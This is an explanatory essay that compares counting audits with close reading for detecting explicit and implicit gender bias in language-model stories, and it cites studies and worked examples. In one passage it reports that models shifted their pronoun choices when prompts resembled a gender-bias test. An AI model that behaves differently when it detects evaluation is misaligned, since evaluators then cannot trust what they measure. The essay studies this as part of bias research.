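# Implicit and Explicit Gender Bias in Model Outputs: Close Reading Compared with Counting

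## What are explicit and implicit gender bias in a text?

Gender bias in a text is a difference in how the text treats women and men that someone can give a reason to object to. Critics and linguists have long studied it in human writing, and researchers now also look for it in the output of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs learn to predict which words come next by training on huge amounts of human writing, and Jacqueline Rowe explains in GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design* that they also pick up the stereotypes in that writing.

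Some gender bias is there in the words and some is not. Here is one stereotype, about women and machines, in three invented versions:

- Women are no good with machines.
- The pump was so simple that even she could fix it.
- Clara worked on the pump all morning and got nowhere. Then her brother came home, tightened one valve, and it ran.

Anyone can quote and dispute the claim that women are no good with machines. "Even she could fix it" contains no claim about women, only that she could fix the pump. That sounds like a compliment until the reader notices that "even" implies she was unlikely to manage it. The story about Clara states even less. It only describes a morning's events, any of which could happen to anybody, and readers infer the moral themselves.

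Explicit bias is gender bias visible in what a text states or in who appears in it, such as a slur, a stated stereotype or a mostly male cast. Implicit bias is gender bias that a text conveys without stating it, through what it presupposes, implies or leaves out, or through events in the plot. Explicit bias can be harder to notice than implicit bias. For example, readers can finish a novel without noticing that nine of its ten engineers are men, but many will notice the implicit bias in a phrase like "even she".

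### How a sentence conveys what it does not state

To presuppose something is to take it for granted as background that the sentence needs. In "Even she could fix it", the word "even" ranks her among the least likely of the people in question to manage the repair. One way to find a presupposition is to dispute the sentence and check what is still assumed. Someone who answers "No, she couldn't" denies that she could make the repair but leaves her low ranking unchallenged. Turning the sentence into a question ("Could even she fix it?") doesn't remove the ranking either. To challenge it, a listener has to interrupt the conversation and ask why the speaker said "even". Most people instead quietly adjust what they treat as shared knowledge so that the conversation can continue, which philosophers of language call accommodation.

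The sentence ranks one person low, perhaps because she is four years old or has her arm in a sling. It conveys a stereotype about women only if readers will assume she is ranked low because she is a woman, and that depends on the surrounding text and on what they already believe. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), a study of how models choose pronouns, likewise treats cultural gender stereotypes as unstated shared assumptions that guide interpretation.

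A writer implies something by giving readers grounds to infer it. If a manager's reference for an engineer praises only her punctuality and good cheer, readers will conclude that her engineering is nothing special, because a manager who thought more highly of it would have said so. Implications are easy to withdraw. Adding "she is the best designer we have had" cancels this one, whereas "even she could fix it, and of course she is brilliant with pumps" sounds odd.

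Plots mostly convey meaning by implication. One failed repair by a woman implies nothing about women. A story comes closer to implying something when a woman's long effort serves only to highlight a man's quick success, and a hundred such stories come closer still if the roles are never reversed. Caponetto and Cepollaro (2023), in *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, endorse a comparison between speech that spreads prejudicial stereotypes and a toxin that builds up silently in the body. The comparison suits these stories because each one looks harmless on its own.

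Ye, Xu and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to define implicit gender bias for language models in *Adversarial Examples Generation for Reducing Implicit Gender Bias in Pre-trained Models*. They held that this bias lies in the whole sentence and that the words alone cannot indicate it. Their "structural" bias ties a gendered pronoun to a neutral noun, as in a sentence about a belly dancer shaking "her" hips. Their "contextual" bias follows no such pattern, and one of their examples is "Your sister could go to College, but would she get a degree?" The boundaries of these definitions are unclear, because a sentence about one dancer may simply be about a woman, and another contextual example states the stereotype outright by reasoning that John must love football because all boys do.

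In their experiment, Ye and colleagues concentrated on structural bias, which software can find by its pattern. Their filter narrowed 73,547 sentences to 663 candidates, and members of the team judged 602 of those to be biased. The filter does not look for contextual bias, which they wrote often requires contextual knowledge and "some degree of human perception".

### Two other things that researchers call implicit

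The word has other meanings in research on language models, and results about those meanings are easy to mistake for evidence about what a text conveys.

In some research, "implicit" describes a prompt, or user request, that hints at the user's gender only through its style. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways. One version used hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" in place of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely", all of which sociolinguists find more often in women's English. The other avoided them. Across four models from 2023 and 2024, requests with these features tended to produce plainer and less formal text, most clearly for emails and job applications. Asking the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name made almost no difference.

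This finding concerns differences in the service users receive. An email about a mid-year review can be plainer without presupposing anything about women, and nobody could detect the problem from that email alone. The models may not be responding to gender itself, since a man who hedges would presumably get the same plain email.

Hints in the prompt do not reliably bring out gender bias. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questions about two people where the correct answer was that nobody could tell. When the text named the people's social groups, the eight models with downloadable weights had an average bias score of 0.05, on a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (fully stereotypical). When the text gave only clues, such as a beard, the average rose to 0.31. Of the six traits tested, though, gender was the least affected and caste the most. Studies also use the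 terms "implicit" and "explicit" differently. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026), a study of feedback on school essays, treats "he" and "she" inside the essay as implicit cues and reserves "explicit" for a prompt that gives the author's gender.

Another usage comes from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys. Someone who sorts faster when "male" shares a key with "career" than when it shares one with "family" shows the stereotypical association. Psychologists have long argued over whether this difference in speed reveals a hidden attitude or only reflects which things a person has most often encountered together.

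Reaction times do not work for language models, so researchers give the model a list of words instead of keys to press. The list mixes career words with family words, and the model must attach a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" to each. If every career word goes to Ben and every family word to Julia, the score is 1. An even split scores 0, and a complete reversal scores −1. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) applies the test to fifteen stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Reasoning lowered the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18, but that of Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 0.52 to 0.49. Because changing one setting can lower the score this much, the score is a poor guide to any fixed inner attitude.

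The psychological vocabulary fits models poorly. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes its subject as "subtle, unconscious, and automatic" bias, but it is unclear what "unconscious" would mean for a model. Cohen and Kincaid (2026) are more careful in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*. They adapted the original test and found a clear gender–career effect in Claude Sonnet-4, a faint one in Gemini 2.5 Pro and no detectable effect in GPT-5. They interpret these effects as facts about how models resolve competing pairings, "not latent psychological states".

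The list version may not measure anything automatic even in people. For *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave it to forty Dutch speakers, using words from a Dutch street language and names that suggested either a migration background or no migration background. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, participants sorted every word according to the stereotype, probably because they had spotted the categories and were answering deliberately. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that for models, the implicit–explicit distinction is mainly one of method, between asking indirectly and asking directly.

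These association tests do not show what a model will write. Attaching "Ben" to "salary" does not portray Ben, and a model that scores exactly zero for bias could still write the story of Clara and the pump. Test conditions may also change a model's behaviour. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) found that models shifted away from "he" and towards "they" when prompts looked more like a test of gender bias. (Gao and Kreiss use "implicit" differently, for the probabilities a model gives to each pronoun rather than the pronoun it picks.) For judging what a story or a letter conveys, the relevant meaning of "implicit" is the one in the pump examples, "conveyed but not stated".

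### Counting, reading and matched pairs

A counting audit tallies surface features of texts, such as pronouns or words on a preset list, and compares the tallies between genders. A close reading interprets a passage slowly, citing evidence from it to explain how its wording and structure produce its meaning. In the story about Clara, an audit would count one woman, one man and a few verbs. Over thousands of stories, it might show that verbs of success appear more often with men. A close reader would point to the contrast between "all morning" and "one valve" and argue that it makes Clara's work a measure of her brother's skill.

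Researchers who count and those who read closely both rely on two dimensions of stereotype from social psychology, agency (acting, deciding and achieving) and communion (warmth, care and relationships). Stereotypes associate men with agency and women with communion. Either trait is fine in a character, but the concern is that the other may be missing, as when a heroine comforts everyone but never makes a decision.

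Communion and agency cover much of the gender stereotyping that models reproduce, but not all of it. Rowe and colleagues built *EuroGEST* (2025), a set of test sentences in 30 European languages, and used it to test 24 models. According to GENDER.ED, the models linked women most strongly with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with toughness, strength, leadership and professionalism. Empathy falls under communion and leadership under agency, but beauty and neatness fall under neither.

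To find out whether gender made the difference, researchers keep everything else the same. Rowe and colleagues do this with single sentences, following "I vacuumed the entire house" with either "she said" or "he said". For longer texts, a matched pair is two outputs from prompts that differ only in a gender cue. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for matched pairs of bedtime stories. Within each pair, they kept the model, the storyteller's role and the family's country of origin the same, and changed only whether the story was for a daughter or a son.

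A single pair of stories proves little, because models choose their words partly at random and the same request sent twice will usually produce two different stories. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore planned five stories for every combination, 67,200 in all. Pairing also exposes a kind of bias that no single text contains. A story in which a girl nurses a bird back to health is unobjectionable on its own, but it suggests bias if the same request made for sons keeps producing stories about a mountain expedition.

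### Why "bias" needs a norm

A consistent difference between texts is not enough to establish bias. If stories for sons have more bravery in them and stories for daughters more kindness, anyone who calls this biased still has to explain what is wrong with it. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many did not include an explanation of why the behaviour they measured was harmful, or to whom. About a third had no apparent moral motivation and often focused on system performance instead. Blodgett and colleagues argued that calling something biased is a judgement that it is bad, so researchers should state what the harm is, who suffers it and why it is harmful.

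They also distinguished two kinds of harm that papers tended to conflate. Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as jobs. Representational harm lies in the portrayal itself, when a system demeans a group or fails to recognise that it exists. About a fifth of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure it. A bedtime story can do representational harm without affecting anyone's job prospects, while a lukewarm reference can do both kinds of harm.

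A close reader, like an auditor, needs a norm for judging bias. One person may object to the pump story because Clara fails. Another may accept her failure but object that her brother's success depends on it, and a third may see no problem until the tenth story with the same ending. Each would ask for a different change, and a reader couldn't tell which from the word "biased" alone.

Muthukumarana and colleagues hold that when nobody has said what a child likes, changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow the capabilities, activities or roles that the stories offer. This norm leaves room for variety and for real personal preferences. A stricter critic, who wanted sons and daughters to get the same mix of stories in every respect, would object to more. They concede that their word counts cannot show a breach of this norm, only that stories differ by gender along stereotyped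 lines. Showing that the stories restrict what a child is offered, they write, "requires additional evidence about how these representations function within narratives".

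## What do counting audits measure, and where do they stop?

Researchers who audit model-written text by counting usually check how often women and men appear, which words appear alongside each, or how often words from a prepared list appear. Software can do all three for more text than any team could read. But someone has to decide beforehand what to count, and the audit misses everything else in the text.

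### Pronouns and other gendered words

The easiest words to count are "he" and "she". In a story with one character, a single pronoun is enough to identify the character's gender, but with two characters it may be unclear whom the pronoun refers to. In "The bear met the farmer at the gate, and she offered him some honey", "she" could be the bear or the farmer. Coreference resolution is the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Software uses grammar and context to sort the mentions in a story into chains, one for each character (for example, "the bear", "she", "her"). The auditor then takes each character's gender from the pronouns in the chain.

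An early counting audit shows how much guesswork the method can involve. In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) took ten sentences without "he" or "she" about each of 2,154 main characters in modern novels, and had GPT-3 continue every sentence five times. Because coreference software makes mistakes, they called a character feminine only if at least 75% of the pronouns linked to that character were feminine, and did the same for masculine characters. Of the 734,560 characters they found, 48.3% had no pronouns at all. For these they looked for titles such as "Mrs", and if there were none, they checked whether at least 90% of babies with the character's name in US birth records had the same gender. They found more masculine than feminine characters in both GPT-3's stories and the novels.

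A cruder method skips coreference and counts all the gendered words in a story. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) did this for 148,082 simple stories from five models, using a list of 14,255 gendered terms such as "Patrick" and "madame". Their gap measure is the male share of a story's gendered terms minus the female share. It is 1 when every gendered term is male, −1 when every one is female, and 0 when male and female terms are equal in number.

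When the prompt asked only for a simple story, four of the five models had average gaps between 0.39 and 0.47, so roughly 70% of the gendered terms were male. The smallest model used slightly more female terms, with a gap of −0.06. For GPT-4o, asking for a trait stereotyped as feminine, such as empathy, lowered the gap by 0.21 on average, and asking for one stereotyped as masculine, such as assertiveness, raised it by 0.10.

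The gap measures how much the story mentions each gender, not how favourably it portrays them. In the story of Clara's failed repair, a word list that included pronouns would count "Clara" and "her" as female and "brother" as male. The gap would be 1/3 − 2/3, or −0.33, so the story would count as favouring women.

An even headcount has the same limit. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a difference of only about 2% between the numbers of women and men in stories about 25 groups of occupations, even before any attempt at correction. This near parity in representation is reassuring, but the count doesn't measure whether the stories portray the women as good at their jobs.

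### Words that appear alongside women and men

Another kind of audit starts from texts whose characters' gender the researcher already knows, and looks for the words that differ most between them. Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, scored each word *w* in German texts from eight models like this:

$$\text{bias}(w) = \log\frac{P(w \mid f)}{P(w \mid m)}$$

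Here P(*w* | *f*) is how likely the word is in texts about women, and P(*w* | *m*) is how likely it is in texts about men. If "football" makes up 2 of every 10,000 words in texts about women and 8 of every 10,000 in texts about men, its score is log(2/8), or −1.39 with natural logarithms. Words equally common in both score 0, and words more common in texts about women score above 0.

Before counting, Gnadt and colleagues removed common function words, reduced the rest to their dictionary forms and stripped gendered endings from nouns. Without that last step, the most "feminine" words in German would include many nouns with feminine endings, such as *Lehrerin* (female teacher). Football words then ranked as the most masculine, and words about fashion and painting as the most feminine. Some of the differences had little to do with gender, though. Names such as "Greta" and "Muhamed" prompted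 the models to write about famous people, and a word associated with one celebrity can look typical of a whole gender.

A UNESCO audit from 2024 made similar comparisons for GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all long outdated. Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* (2024) reported that one model gave women domestic roles four times as often as men. Women appeared with words like "home" and "children", and men's names with "business" and "salary". According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Challenging systematic prejudices*, the audit also covered how favourably the models wrote about each gender and how varied the texts were.

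Lucy and Bamman compared topics instead of single words. They sorted the vocabulary of their stories into fifty groups with a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur in the same texts. Stories about feminine characters contained more about family, emotions and body parts, while stories about masculine characters contained more about politics, war, sport and crime.

The opening sentences could have caused this, since a novel's female characters may start out in more domestic scenes. To check, Lucy and Bamman paired stories in which GPT-3 had made the same character "she" in one and "he" in the other, then repeated the comparison. The largest differences all shrank but kept their direction, so the pattern probably comes partly from the openings and partly from the character's gender.

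Even a well-controlled result of this kind shows only that women and family words appear together, as they also do in a story about a woman who abandons her family and goes to sea.

### Dictionary rates and the log-rate ratio

Researchers can also choose the words in advance. To test whether a model gives sons more agency than daughters, they take a list of agency words such as "decide", "lead" and "win", and count matches in stories written for each. Longer stories contain more of everything, so they divide by length to get a rate, usually per 1,000 words. The log-rate ratio then compares the two rates:

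$$\text{log-rate ratio} = \log\left(\frac{\text{matches for sons} \,/\, \text{words for sons}}{\text{matches for daughters} \,/\, \text{words for daughters}}\right)$$

Here are some invented counts:

| | Stories for sons | Stories for daughters | Log-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total words | 8,000 | 10,000 | |
| Agency words | 96 (12 per 1,000) | 90 (9 per 1,000) | log(12/9) = 0.29 |
| Communion words | 80 (10 per 1,000) | 150 (15 per 1,000) | log(10/15) = −0.41 |

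The rate of agency words is a third higher in the stories for sons, although the raw counts, 96 and 90, are almost equal. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical. A word that is twice as common for sons scores 0.69 and one that is half as common scores −0.69, whereas the plain ratios, 2 and 0.5, look like differences of unequal size.

Small counts can produce large scores. If a word appears three times for sons and once for daughters in texts of equal length, the log-rate ratio is 1.10, nearly four times the agency figure in the table, but based on only four occurrences. If the word never appears for daughters, the ratio is undefined. Small counts occur in real audits. A list of career words used by Muthukumarana and colleagues matched only 320 times in more than 60,000 bedtime stories.

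The score also depends on the list. "Strong" is presumably listed to count descriptions like "strong swimmer", but it also counts "strong smell". Lucy and Bamman worried that counting listed words gives too much weight to common ones and misses related words that aren't on the list, so they scored every verb and adjective attached to a main character by its similarity to the listed words, based on the contexts in which the words appear. Feminine characters got more description of their looks and scored lower on power, and both differences remained in the paired stories. Openings in which the character did something powerful barely helped. Characters who weren't masculine still scored lower on power after such an opening than masculine characters did in general.

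### *Neutrality Bites*: 23,800 stories about animals

Pronoun counting is most useful for noticing what is missing. For *Neutrality Bites* (2026), Finkley, Li and Walsh had six models write up to three sentences continuing a story from a line such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". The prompts used seven animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig and rabbit) and four destinations (farm, kitchen, river and store). They also varied each model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and ran every combination 50 times, producing 23,800 stories.

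Nothing in the opening indicates the animal's gender. Finkley and colleagues sorted the stories by the pronouns the model then used for the animal: feminine, masculine, neutral ("it" or "they"), or none, where the text just repeats "the bear". They compared the results with 1,327 stories that people had written for an earlier survey by the data-journalism outlet The Pudding. The last column of this table gives the feminine share of the stories that use a gendered pronoun for the animal.

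| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
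| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Only 513 of the 23,800 stories had a feminine animal, and more than half of those animals were cats. There were 8 female bears in 3,400 bear stories. Temperature made little difference. The destination mattered somewhat more, but kitchen stories did not have more female characters. Of the animals who went to the kitchen, 1.8% were feminine, compared with 2.8% of those who went to the river.

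Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were about six times less likely than people to write a feminine animal, but they compare model stories about all four destinations with a survey that used only the river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were feminine, compared with 13.4% in the survey, so the models were nearly five times less likely to write a feminine animal. They were also somewhat less likely to write a masculine one, at 31.6%. The people surveyed were readers of The Pudding who chose to take part, and may not be typical, but these limitations don't come close to explaining the difference between 2.8% and 13.4%.

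The software could also have miscounted female animals, though a check suggests it counted too many rather than too few. Finkley and colleagues compared its labels with their own for 200 stories, 50 from each category. Its average F1 score was 0.95, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (the share of stories given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of stories deserving a label that get it). For feminine animals, recall was perfect but precision was only 0.80, and the other figures imply that all ten mistakes were stories wrongly labelled feminine. If the same proportion of the 513 were wrong, the real number would be about 410, or 1.7%, and the software's errors would be making the models look better than they are.

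No single story in this collection would seem biased to a reader. A story about a male bear who goes to the river isn't sexist, but someone would need to read 425 bear stories, on average, to find a female bear. A close reader can notice what one text leaves out, but only a count can show that thousands of texts leave out the same thing.

### Is "it" neutral?

The 57.2% figure combines neutral and ungendered animals, based on a human judgement that the two are similar. Almost all of the neutral pronouns were "it", and only two stories used "they" for a single animal. Finkley and colleagues compared two of OLMo's stories, one in which a pig is "it" and one in which it is always "the pig". They read the two as having much the same effect, though they add that "it" may make the pig more of an object.

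One could welcome the neutral category, because a child can imagine an "it" as a girl or a boy. Finkley and colleagues disagree, because they see neutrality that mostly displaces female characters as erasing them. The choice between these views changes which models look biased. Mistral Medium has the second-lowest share of masculine animals, which looks good if "it" is a fair outcome. But if the neutral stories are excluded, Mistral is the worst of the six models. It produced nine feminine animals in 4,200 stories, and all of them were cats.

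Readers may also picture an "it" as male. UW News reported in *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) that people in the human survey made every animal male more often than female. Linguists have a related idea called markedness, which is that writers tend to mention a gender or race when it departs from what they treat as the default, and otherwise leave it out. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "CEO" for a man and "female CEO" for a woman. If that habit extends to bears, many readers take a bear with no stated gender to be male. Somebody would have to ask readers what they imagined to settle this, because counting more pronouns won't show it.

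Markedness can also mislead an audit in the other direction, when the researcher adds labels that writers normally omit. Kohankhaki and colleagues found that models wrongly rated sentences containing "White" as negative unusually often. They suspect the models were reacting to how odd it is to state that label. Their experiments were about race, but an audit that compares "male nurse" with "female nurse" could have the same problem.

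The reason the models avoid gender is unknown. Walsh hypothesizes in UW News that AI companies use neutrality to avoid bias where gender is ambiguous, but adds that because the models are largely proprietary, "we can only poke at them from the outside". English usage may explain some of the avoidance, since people often call animals "it", and nearly half of the human stories also gave the animal no gender.

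### What a count leaves out

Consider two very short stories:

- Nora led the climb. Tom was frightened and followed.
- Tom led the climb. Nora was frightened and followed.

Two stories can contain the same words even though the leader in one is the follower in the other. An audit that pools the words of a whole story, as the bedtime-story audit by Muthukumarana and colleagues does, gives both stories identical scores for agency.

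Software can fix this particular problem. Lucy and Bamman used a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, to collect only the verbs and adjectives that apply to a main character. "Led" is then assigned to Nora in one story and to Tom in the other. But the parser doesn't show whether the climb succeeded. "Nora fought her way up the north face" gives her the same verb whether she reaches the summit or has to be carried down. In the pump story, "worked" and "tightened" could both count as agency, although only the brother succeeds.

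Counting words also discards their order. "She was brave until the storm came, and then she was afraid" has the same words as "She was afraid until the storm came, and then she was brave", but the first describes someone losing her nerve and the second describes her finding courage, a common plot in children's books.

Negation is easier to handle, up to a point. Muthukumarana and colleagues leave out words that the software recognises as negated, so they don't count "she was not brave" as bravery. But they don't count it as timidity either, and a rule that looks for "not" will probably miss the negation in "nobody had ever called her brave".

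The meaning of a stereotype also depends on who is speaking. An audit that searches for stated stereotypes would flag "Girls can't sail" whether the narrator presents it as true or a harbour master says it just before the heroine proves him wrong, although the second use sets up the opposite message. Irony is even harder to handle. In "Her brother, that brilliant navigator, had brought them to the wrong island", a dictionary-based count would record "brilliant" as praise, although the sentence mocks the brother.

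Auditors accept these losses because anyone who applies the same word list to the same stories gets the same number, whereas readers can interpret the same stories differently. And if such errors are equally common in stories about girls and boys, they may largely cancel out when a researcher compares thousands of each.

Counting errors do not cancel out when the count discards the information that shows the bias. Suppose a model tends to write heroines who struggle bravely and then need rescuing, and heroes who succeed easily. The heroines' struggles would fill their stories with words like "fought", "tried" and "determined". Girls might then score higher than boys for agency in the audit, and a larger sample would only make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

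### Does a short test predict a long text?

Generating and counting thousands of stories takes time, so many bias tests use a few words instead. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) examined whether these short tests predict what models do in longer, more realistic writing. Its short test gave the model a prompt such as "accountant is" and added up the probabilities that the next word would be male ("he", "his", "boy") or female ("she", "her", "girl"). The test covered forty occupations, half with mostly female workers and half with mostly male.

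For the long versions, they asked for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation, a profile of an imaginary person using an AI product, and a paragraph for people learning English. They generated at least thirty texts for each occupation and task, and classified each text as male or female by the majority of its pronouns.

They then calculated three scores for every test:

- **Neutrality** is the average imbalance between male and female, ignoring its direction. Despite the name, a high score is bad.
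- **Skew** is the average imbalance with the direction kept, so it shows whether the model favours men overall.
- **Stereotype** is how often the gender matches the occupation's real majority, minus how often it goes against it.

The scores can differ sharply for the same model. A model that made every nurse a woman and every engineer a man would have a perfect skew of 0 if it wrote about both occupations equally often, because the two imbalances cancel. Its neutrality and stereotype scores would both be 1, the worst possible.

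Lum and colleagues ranked seven models by the short test and again by each long task. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Across the three scores and three tasks, the nine correlations averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. Using the short test to pick the least biased model would have led to the wrong choice in all nine comparisons. The long tasks did not predict each other much better. With two more models included, the average correlations between tasks ranged from 0.04 to 0.18.

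With only seven models, a correlation of 0.57 could easily be chance. The study shows that nobody should rely on short tests without evidence, which is close to what Lum and colleagues conclude, but it does not prove that the tests are useless. It also compares one count with another, because they scored the long texts by pronouns too. A bedtime story in which a girl becomes an engineer would count as countering the stereotype even if her brother did all her homework.

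Audit results may not carry over from one model to another either. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models from 2025 and 2026 who might have written sentences in the style of a young child, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure. Mistral Small 4 attributed boyish sentences to girls more often than it attributed girlish sentences to boys. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the opposite, and Qwen never attributed a boyish sentence to a girl. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned the same way as Mistral, but its result was no longer statistically significant when three control pairs that stated the writer's gender were excluded. The other five models showed no clear difference.

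## How does a close reading of a generated text work?

University English departments developed close reading in the twentieth century to study poems. Critics later applied it to novels and even recipes, and it works in much the same way on a model's story. The new difficulty is that the story may have no author who intended a meaning.

### From poems to unstated assumptions

According to Berthoff (1980), the Cambridge lecturer I. A. Richards influenced the principles of close reading more than any other critic. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), which grew out of asking students to comment on poems without telling them who wrote them, Richards distinguished what an utterance states from the state of mind it expresses. Most people attend to the statement because they are eager to find out whether they agree with it. Richards thought this made many arguments futile, since nobody can usefully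 attack an opinion before working out what it expresses.

Richards also divided meaning into four kinds, which the literary theory website Literariness (2016) lists as sense (what someone says), feeling (their attitude to the subject), tone (their attitude to the audience) and intention (their aim). In "Even she could fix it", the sense is that she could fix the pump. The feeling is a low expectation of her. The tone is confiding, as if the listener shares that expectation, and the intention may only be to reassure someone that the pump is easy to fix. Any bias is in the feeling and the tone, so checking whether she could fix the pump would miss it.

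The New Critics, an American group most active in the 1940s and 1950s, adopted Richards's principles. In *The Formalist Critics*, Brooks (1951) wrote that the main concern of criticism is unity, or how the parts of a work combine into a whole. He also recommended reading as an ideal reader would. He admitted that no such reader exists, but thought it would be worse to treat every interpretation as equally good or to settle for whatever the interpretations have in common.

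Looking for unity in a story helps when reading for bias, because the last line can change what the first line conveys. But a unified story can still be unfair, as when every detail helps to humiliate the heroine.

Feminist critics in the 1970s wrote about this unfairness. Kate Millett's *Sexual Politics* (1970) opens with sex scenes by Henry Miller and Norman Mailer, two admired novelists. Millett asked who gives the orders in these scenes and who submits, and concluded that the scenes are about power. Judith Fetterley, in *The Resisting Reader* (1978), examined how stories lead readers to take one side. "Rip Van Winkle" is a comic tale about a man who escapes a nagging wife by sleeping for twenty years. A woman who enjoys the joke has to side with Rip against the wife, and so, in Fetterley's view, against herself.

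In *The Madwoman in the Attic* (1979), Sandra Gilbert and Susan Gubar paid attention to who is missing from "Snow White". They pointed out that the king hardly appears, and proposed that readers still hear him in the voice of the mirror that ranks women by their beauty.

The method also works on texts that few people would call literature. In the textbook chapter *Gender Criticism*, Ford reads two recipes from the "Game" section of a small-town cookbook. One contributor appears as "Mrs. Charles T. Dekuester (Doris Van Vleit)", with her husband's name first and her own in brackets. Ford takes this as a sign that a woman's identity depended on her husband's, and also infers that the men went hunting while the women stayed at home and cooked. Anyone can check the names in the text, but the inference about hunting is a guess about the town, because neither recipe indicates who shot the birds.

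In *A Theory of Literary Production* (1966), the French critic Pierre Macherey argued that some gaps in a work exist because filling them would expose a contradiction in the beliefs it depends on. Critics call looking for such gaps symptomatic reading, because the reader takes a gap as evidence of an underlying problem, as a doctor does with a symptom.

One of Macherey's examples is Jules Verne's *The Mysterious Island*, in which castaways seem to master a wild island through their own science and hard work. They then discover that Captain Nemo was there before them and has been secretly helping them. For Macherey, Nemo exposes the flaw in a story about conquering untouched nature unaided. Some critics distrust looking beneath a text's surface, but feminist readers have found it useful for asking why a character is missing or a skill goes unexplained.

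### Six questions

There is no official procedure for close reading. But for a story, much of what these critics did comes down to six questions:

1. What does the wording take for granted?
2. Through whose eyes do readers see events?
3. Who decides and acts, and who is on the receiving end?
4. Who needs rescuing, and who ends up better or worse off?
5. What goes unexplained?
6. How does the ending make readers judge what came before?

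Each answer should point to particular words, so that someone who disagrees has something to argue about.

Narratology, the study of how stories are built, supplies some of the terms for close reading. The narrator is the voice that tells the story, and focalization is the choice of whose perceptions the narrator passes on. Gérard Genette introduced the term focalization in *Narrative Discourse* (1972) because critics kept confusing who speaks in a story with who sees. A story has internal focalization when readers get only what one character perceives, external focalization when they get only what an onlooker could observe, and zero focalization when the narrator knows more than any character. A heroine can appear in every sentence of a story without readers ever getting her perceptions.

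For the questions about action and rescue, many critics borrow from Vladimir Propp, who analysed Russian fairy tales in *Morphology of the Folktale* (1928). Propp found seven roles:

| Role | What the character does |
|---|---|
| Hero | Sets out on the search |
| Villain | Does harm and fights the hero |
| Dispatcher | Sends the hero off |
| Donor | Gives the hero something useful, often magical |
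| Helper | Assists or rescues the hero |
| Princess (and her father) | The person the hero seeks, and the father who sets the hero tasks |
| False hero | Claims the credit for what the hero did |

A role is a set of actions, so one character can play several roles or switch between them. In *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated Stories*, Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025) point out that Propp's scheme makes the hero male and the object of desire female. They renamed these roles the "main character" and the "desired character" when they used the scheme to prompt models for stories.

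### Two stories with the same counts

Suppose someone asks a model for a 60-word story about a girl who rows to an island to find a lost lamb, and then makes the same request about a boy. Here is an invented matched pair:

> Mina decided to row to the island, where a lost lamb was crying. She was brave, but fog came down. From the pier, her uncle saw her boat drifting in circles. He rowed out and led her home, then fetched the lamb too. She hugged him. "You have a kind heart," he said. She promised never to go out alone again.

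> Milo decided to row to the island, where a lost lamb was crying. He was brave, but fog came down. He could not see the oars. On the pier his aunt rang her bell, and the sound led him home, the lamb between his feet. She hugged him. "You have a kind heart," she said. "Next time, take the big boat."

A counting audit with "decided", "brave" and "led" on its agency list, and "hugged" and "kind" on its communion list, would find no difference:

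| | Mina's story | Milo's story |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 61 | 61 |
| Gendered pronouns for the child | 6 | 6 |
| Gendered pronouns for the adult | 3 | 3 |
| Agency words | 3 | 3 |
| Communion words | 2 | 2 |

The log-rate ratio is zero for both agency and communion.

A close reader might begin with the word "too". "Then fetched the lamb too" presupposes that the uncle had already fetched something else, which can only be Mina. She set out to fetch the lamb, but the wording makes her, like the lamb, something her uncle fetched.

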